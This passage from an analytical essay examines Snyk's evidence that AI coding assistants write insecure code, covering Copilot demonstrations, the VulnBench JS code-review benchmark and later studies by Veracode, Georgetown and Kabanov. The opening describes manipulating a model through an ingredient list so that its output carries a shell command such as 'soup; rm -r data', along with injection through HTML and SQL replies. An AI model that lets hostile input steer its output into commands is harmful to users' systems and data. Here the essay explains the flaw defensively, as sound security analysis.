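The line builds a command as text and passes it to the operating system's shell, which treats a semicolon as the start of a new command. If the recipe's name were `soup; rm -r data`, the shell would run the script and then delete a folder called `data`. An attacker cannot set the name directly, but could try to use the list of ingredients to manipulate the model into returning such a name. The flaw is real, and passing the name to the script as a separate argument, without a shell, would have avoided it. As in Degges's post, this is a single suggestion, with no indication of how often Copilot would make it.

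The other two cases concern applications that trust a model's output. One is a chat page that inserts the model's replies as HTML, so a script in a reply could run in the user's browser. The other saves replies to a database with a query built by joining strings, so SQL in a reply could change the query. Tal does not say that an AI wrote either application. Both cases illustrate a mistake that any programmer could make when building on a language model, and they are not evidence about the security of code from AI assistants.

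The details also weaken the demonstrations. The chat page inserts the user's own messages in the same unsafe way, so that flaw would exist even without a model. In the database example, Tal gets the model to repeat a command that deletes a table of users. The attack would fail as printed because the command starts by closing a single quotation mark, but the application puts the reply in double quotation marks. An attacker could easily fix this, so the vulnerability is real.

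### VulnBench JS 1.0

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* tests models as code reviewers, so its results do not show how often models write vulnerabilities. Their performance as reviewers matters because many programmers now ask an agent to check code, including code it has just written. If the same agent gives different answers about the same code, a clean result from one scan is weaker evidence that the code is secure.

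Snyk used ten small JavaScript web applications. Snyk Code found 44 vulnerabilities in them, which Snyk used as the reference set for scoring the models. Five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models, running in Claude Code, then received the same instruction to audit each project. They could read the project's files but not the reference set. The configurations differed in model and in effort setting, which affects how much a model reasons before it answers. Snyk Code and each of the five configurations scanned every project five times, for a total of 300 runs.

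The scores combine two measures. Precision is the share of a model's reports that match the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model makes 10 reports and 8 of them match findings in a reference set of 16, its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 62%. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Snyk counted a report as a match if the model named the right type of vulnerability, even if it gave the wrong file or line.

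The table gives the main results. "Extra findings" are distinct reports outside the reference set, which Snyk counted separately for each configuration.

| Configuration | F1 | Precision | Recall | Extra findings | Extra findings seen in only one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium | 75.4% | 91.5% | 68.0% | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 75.2% | 89.8% | 68.2% | 6 | 1 |
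| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 68.8% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 67.4% | 62.6% | 80.9% | 60 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 64.9% | 58.6% | 81.3% | 54 | 25 |

Snyk Code's perfect score follows from the benchmark's design, because Snyk Code produced the reference set and any later scan with the same output must score 100%. A scanner that missed half of the vulnerabilities would also score 100% against its own list if it missed the same ones each time. Snyk acknowledges this, calling the reference set "circular if treated as a universal truth set", and says F1 measures only agreement with Snyk Code. Its list of highlights nevertheless includes the "24.6-point gap" between Snyk Code and the best model, which readers could easily mistake for a difference in accuracy.

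The reported scores also seem to be averages over projects. Precision of 91.5% and recall of 68.0% would give an F1 of 78.0%, but Snyk reports 75.4%. The same configuration matched 25 of the 44 distinct reference findings, which would give a recall of 57% rather than 68.0%. Snyk could have calculated F1 and recall for each project and then averaged them, which could explain both differences. This method would give a tiny project with one vulnerability as much weight as the largest project.

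#### How repeatable the findings were

Snyk's main result is about repeatability, which can be measured without a correct list of vulnerabilities. Across the five Claude configurations, 80 of the 161 findings outside the reference set appeared in only one of five runs, and 22 appeared in all five. Of the 158 findings that matched the reference set, 134 appeared in all five runs. Snyk concludes that the models reported known vulnerabilities consistently, but that their other findings were erratic.

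The contrast is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because Snyk seems to have judged the two groups by different standards. A finding needed only the right type to match the reference set, but an extra finding counted as the same across runs only if the model gave the same type, file and line each time. If a model reported one extra flaw on line 40 in the first run and on line 41 in the second, Snyk would have counted two extra findings, each seen once. Snyk notes that other ways of grouping the reports would change the percentages, but does not give results for any.

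The instability also varied by model. The two Sonnet configurations and Opus 4.7 produced 79 of the 80 one-off findings, and the two Opus 4.6 configurations produced only one. A team using Opus 4.6 would have seen almost the same list each time, though the list would have included fewer of Snyk Code's findings.

#### Two SQL cases

All five configurations reported two SQL injections that were not in the reference set, and they did so in every run. Snyk examined both. In one project, a route joined a username into a query and passed it to this function:

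```javascript
function dbQuery(sql) {
  console.log("Query:", sql);
  return [];
}
```

The function only prints the query and returns an empty list. It isn't connected to a database, so there is nothing to attack, and Snyk counts the report as a model error. Snyk is right by the strict definition of a vulnerability, although a human reviewer might still flag the line in case someone later connected a database.

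In another project, the models objected to this line, which deletes an item from a to-do list:

```javascript
db.prepare("DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = " + id).all()
```

Here the query does run, and Snyk accepts that Snyk Code probably missed a real vulnerability. The benchmark still counted the report against the models, as it did their error in the other project, and did not penalize Snyk Code for the miss. These two cases show that the extra findings cannot be assumed to be false alarms. They also show that repeatability is a poor guide to correctness, since the models were as consistent when they were wrong as when they were right.

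The models scored worst on the same to-do list application. The best configuration there, Opus 4.6 on high effort, had an F1 of 40.0% and missed every path traversal flaw in the reference set. These flaws let an attacker trick a program into opening or deleting a file outside the intended folder. Snyk attributes the result to models finding one example of a repeated flaw and failing to list the rest, a task better suited to a scanner that traces data through the whole program.

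That is plausible, but some of the missed findings may not be exploitable. In the code Snyk published, the application deletes an attachment using the file name stored in its database. Whether an attacker can abuse this depends on whether users can choose that name or the server generates it, which the published code does not show. Snyk acknowledges that the reference set may overstate some issues. An independent expert review of all the findings, including Snyk Code's, would have resolved this. Snyk said it planned to use an independent source of correct answers in a later release.

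#### Later tests and newer models

In August, Snyk (2026) described the June results more loosely. It wrote that about half of the findings in one case did not repeat, "producing a backlog of false positives". That proportion applies only to extra findings, and the benchmark did not establish how many of those were false.

The August post presents another benchmark, on repairing vulnerabilities. Each of about 150 code samples came with one test for whether the vulnerability was gone and another for whether the code still worked. This scoring method is better because it does not depend on Snyk Code's assessment of the repair. Claude Opus 4.6 passed both tests on 74.6% of samples without help and on 85.4% when Snyk gave it examples of expert fixes for the same kind of weakness. However, Snyk used Snyk Code to find the original vulnerabilities, so the samples exclude any that it misses. Snyk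 also does not say whether it kept fixes for the test samples out of the examples.

New models have appeared since the June benchmark. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test in which the security company Echo had three of them scan the same three open-source projects. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. After removing duplicates, false positives and other invalid reports, Echo had 121 potential issues. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one.

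Echo's figures measure disagreement between models, whereas Snyk measured how much each configuration's results varied between runs. A model that reports different issues in each run will also disagree with other models, and Echo's figures do not separate that effect from lasting differences in what the models can find. They therefore do not show whether the newer models are more repeatable than the ones Snyk tested.

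## How Snyk's findings were used, and what other measurements show

Snyk's surveys and demonstrations all lead to the same recommendation. Set out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. AI coding assistants write vulnerable code.
2. Developers trust that code too much.
3. Assistants produce code faster than security staff can review it.
4. Organisations should therefore scan every suggestion automatically, with a tool that is independent of the assistant.

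Snyk's evidence for the first premise consists of demonstrations by Degges and Tal, which show that Copilot can write vulnerable code but not how often it does, and survey answers about "issues" with AI code. The evidence for the second is that 75.8% of respondents called AI code more secure than human code, and the evidence for the third is that 58.7% said their AppSec team was struggling. VulnBench is relevant to the conclusion because it suggests that scanners give more repeatable results than language models, though not that they are more accurate.

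The case for scanning depends mostly on the first premise. Scanning costs little compared with a breach, so it makes sense even if vulnerabilities are fairly rare and developers are suitably wary of them. The other two premises mainly make scanning more urgent.

### Press reports and an academic citation

The results of the 2023 survey lost detail as others reported them. The survey found that 9.7% of teams had automated about three quarters or more of their scans. SiliconANGLE reported that fewer than 10% had "implemented automated security checks", which would mean that over 90% had no automated checks.

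Snyk asked respondents only how often security policies were bypassed in their organisation, so the answers don't show what share of developers bypass them or whether the respondents do so themselves. But CIO Dive reported that more than three quarters of developers bypass the rules, and DevClass wrote that over half of the respondents were themselves "happy to bypass security policies".

DevClass was otherwise the most careful of the three. It said that Snyk sells scanners and that the Stanford study covered only students, and added that a professional should reject a query built by joining strings.

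Press coverage also overstated the Copilot demonstration. Degges wrote that Copilot "may" suggest insecure code when a codebase already has security problems, and offered one "concrete example", a single pair of suggestions that cannot show how often this happens. TechTarget introduced this as research showing that assistants "often amplify" existing flaws, though its article went on to describe the example accurately. ITPro's *Developers relying on GitHub Copilot could be creating dangerously flawed code* called the post an "analysis" and later a "study".

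Snyk's claim that Copilot may replicate weaknesses from a user's existing code reached the academic literature through a news story. A revised version of *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the claim to Snyk but cites only an InfoWorld article by Paul Krill, headlined "GitHub Copilot makes insecure code even less secure, Snyk says". The paper keeps the "may", so its wording is closer to Snyk's than the headline is. Its reference leads to a journalist's account rather than to the two Copilot suggestions behind the claim.

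Fu and colleagues' own data are much better evidence for the first premise. They searched public GitHub projects for code that developers had described as the work of Copilot or two similar tools, and found 733 snippets. Using static analysis tools and then a manual check, they found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. People had kept this code in their projects, whereas some studies use prompts designed to elicit insecure code. However, the sample covers only developers who labelled their AI code, and the study did not compare the snippets with human code from the same projects.

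### The claim that 80% of snippets were flawed

In *GitHub Copilot Security Flaws*, a blog post that advertises "2026 data", Morken writes that Snyk analysed thousands of AI-generated snippets and found security issues in about 80% of them. Morken gives no title, date or link for this study. Snyk's main publications on AI-written code are surveys, a few demonstrations, and benchmarks on finding and repairing vulnerabilities. None of them measured what share of several thousand AI-written snippets had flaws. The repair benchmark used only about 150 samples, all vulnerable by design.

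The 80% figure is very close to the 79.9% of respondents who reported policy bypassing in Snyk's 2023 survey, so someone may have mistaken that result for a rate of flaws. This is only a guess, since 80% is a round number and could have another source. Without a study to support it, the claim should not count as evidence.

### Georgetown's "nearly half"

In May 2025 Snyk launched its AI Trust Platform, a group of products that includes a chat assistant, an agent that repairs vulnerabilities and a tool that enforces security policies. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk launches AI Trust Platform to address security in AI-driven software development* (2025) cited a Georgetown University study for the claim that "almost half of all AI-generated code is insecure". It is unclear from the article whether this wording is Snyk's or the reporter's.

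A month later, Snyk's *Why AI Trust Will Shape Your Next Decade of Software Development* (2025) stated, without citing a source, that "nearly half of AI-generated code is insecure". Just before this, Snyk gave an estimate that AI could be writing up to 90% of code by the end of 2025, so readers could easily conclude that nearly half of all new software would soon be insecure.

The figure matches a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same 67 requests for C programs. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Code Llama, WizardCoder and Mistral, all as they stood in early 2024. The requests came from a dataset whose creators wrote each one to elicit a particular weakness. One request was for a program that reads a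 number from the command line and adds a fixed amount to it. Such a program goes wrong if the result is too large for the space allotted to store it.

The researchers then ran the programs through ESBMC, a tool that searches for inputs that would make a program break a safety rule, for example by reading past the end of an array. About 48% of the programs compiled but failed this check, and about 30% passed. The rest did not compile or had an inconclusive result. About 62% of the programs with a conclusive result failed.

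These figures don't show how often AI-written code in general is insecure. Ji and colleagues call their result a "rough upper bound" on the insecure code that models produce with minimal intervention, and warn that their prompts do not represent ordinary programming. The most common bugs were memory errors, which are much more common in C than in languages such as Python. An attacker may also not be able to exploit every bug that ESBMC detects. After giving the figure, Snyk's post listed threats including prompt injection and data theft, neither of which the CSET test covered.

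Snyk and Georgetown cite each other. Ji and colleagues at Georgetown use Snyk's 2023 survey as evidence that people trust AI code too readily, though they name Snyk only in their endnotes. They also report that 96% of "surveyed developers" used AI coding tools, but that figure was for teams. The 48% figure that Snyk quotes from Georgetown does not depend on Snyk's work. Snyk and Georgetown's agreement on overtrust, however, may rest on a single survey.

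### Veracode's benchmark

Veracode, which also sells scanners, published more recent measurements in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Its benchmark has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. In each task, the model has to write a function from a comment that describes it without mentioning security. Every function has both a secure and an insecure solution, and Veracode uses its own scanner to check whether the model's version is vulnerable.

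In July 2026, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. That total includes earlier rounds of testing, and only 11 of the models were new. The pass rates differed enormously by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
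| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

In log injection, unfiltered user input ends up in a program's log file, where an attacker can use it to forge entries. The pass rate in July would have been about 85% if Veracode had tested only the first two flaws, and about 14% if it had tested only the last two. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose, and it does not mean that 44% of AI-written code is vulnerable. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless reports that AI "ships a security hole in nearly half" of its code.

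The 56% may not be the average for all 100-plus models. Veracode gives averages of 51% for models that specialise in coding and 52% for general-purpose models, so the average across both groups can't be 56%. Most likely, 56% is the average for the 11 new models, while the breakdowns include older ones. The published scores are consistent with this. Six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53% and the best scored 68%, so the other four would need to average about 60% to bring the average to 56%.

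On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain" since its tests began. The average had risen to 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Vonk (2026) found in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the 62% matches the average of the 18 models on the leaderboard, but the four types of flaw average 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may have used different numbers of tasks per category, but the design Veracode published in the spring had equal numbers. The breakdowns may again include older models, in which case the newest models have probably improved on individual flaws by more than the table shows.

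Vonk also points out that July's average covered 11 models and October's covered 18, so the six-point rise does not show that any particular model improved. This matters less to someone choosing a model now, because the newer models are the ones available. The weakest models still scored between 44% and 50%.

The best score improved less than Veracode's announcement implies. The announcement gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The best score therefore rose by one percentage point in a year, which is less than one task out of 80.

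### Kabanov's study

Checkmarx, another company that sells security scanners, funded a 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report. Checkmarx says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Kabanov gave 200 tasks to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. CyberSecEval tests short pieces of code, while SusVibes has the model work in open-source projects that once contained real vulnerabilities.

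The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task targeted. This standard is stricter than Veracode's, which does not test whether the code works, so the results are not comparable. Kabanov's tasks were built around known weaknesses, so everyday programming tasks would presumably give better results.

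Kabanov tried several ways of improving the results. Telling the models to follow security best practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks in real projects. Asking them to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Having a model first write a threat model, an account of how someone might attack the code, helped more and raised the share of working and secure answers to between 43% and 49%. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

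Lagonsin writes that even then, about half of the tasks produced insecure code. Some of those answers may have failed because they did not work, so the insecure share could be lower.

These results support Snyk's first premise better than Snyk's own evidence does. Recent models still often write vulnerable code when a task gives them a natural opportunity and nobody mentions security. How often this happens in everyday work is less certain. Fu and colleagues came closest to measuring it, but with tools that are now old.

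### Trust and the amount of code to review

The evidence on trust has improved much less. Snyk has not repeated the question behind its 75.8% figure. SRLabs, a German security consultancy, cites a survey in which only 48% of respondents said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it (adding it to a project's recorded history).

The two figures do not form a trend, because Snyk asked a mix of managers, security staff and developers to compare AI code with human code, while the other survey asked people about their own habits. A developer can consider AI code safer than a colleague's and still check every line, or distrust it and skip the check because of a deadline. "Always" also excludes someone who checks nine times out of ten. SRLabs itself advises readers not to treat the exact percentages as universal.

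SRLabs puts more weight on Snyk's third premise. It argues that the problem is how easily people can now produce changes that nobody else on the team understands, and not that the code is worse. If so, organisations need more checking even where AI code is as good as human code. Veracode says that AI writes roughly half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, but that figure does not measure how much code those organisations can review.

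SRLabs cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, as an example of overloaded reviewers. In January 2026 the project stopped paying people who reported vulnerabilities because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted fewer low-quality reports and less work checking them. The case is about vulnerability reports rather than AI-written code, but Snyk's remedy carries a similar risk, because a scanner that raises many false alarms gives reviewers more to check.

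### Whether the scanner must come from another company

Snyk's premises support an independent check on AI-written code, but not necessarily one from a separate vendor. Fu and colleagues asked Copilot Chat, the conversational version of Copilot, to repair flaws in code that Copilot had written. Its ordinary fix command repaired 19.3% of them. When the researchers also gave it the scanners' warnings, it repaired up to 55.5%. One of those scanners was CodeQL, which GitHub makes, as it does Copilot. A scanner seems to help because it works differently from the model, whoever sells it.

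GitHub took a similar position in its reply to Degges, which TechTarget printed. It recommended its own scanning products alongside review by experienced engineers, and said teams should not depend on any single tool. Degges also went beyond Snyk's sales argument, recommending manual review, coding guidelines and security training as well as scanning.

Snyk combines the two roles in its own products. It advertises a process in which an assistant writes code and Snyk scans it, then repairs the flaws with its own AI tool, Agent Fix.

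Customers still have reasons to buy a scanner from a separate company. A business that sells both an assistant and a scanner has less incentive to publicise the assistant's mistakes, and a second scanner with different rules may catch flaws that the first misses. But Snyk would need to show how Snyk Code performs against rival scanners on AI-written code, and VulnBench compared Snyk Code only with language models.

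The strongest counterpoint to the case for scanners is that AI can also find and fix flaws. When it can also write a machine-checked proof that code has a particular security property, that proof is a stronger guarantee of that property than a clean scan.
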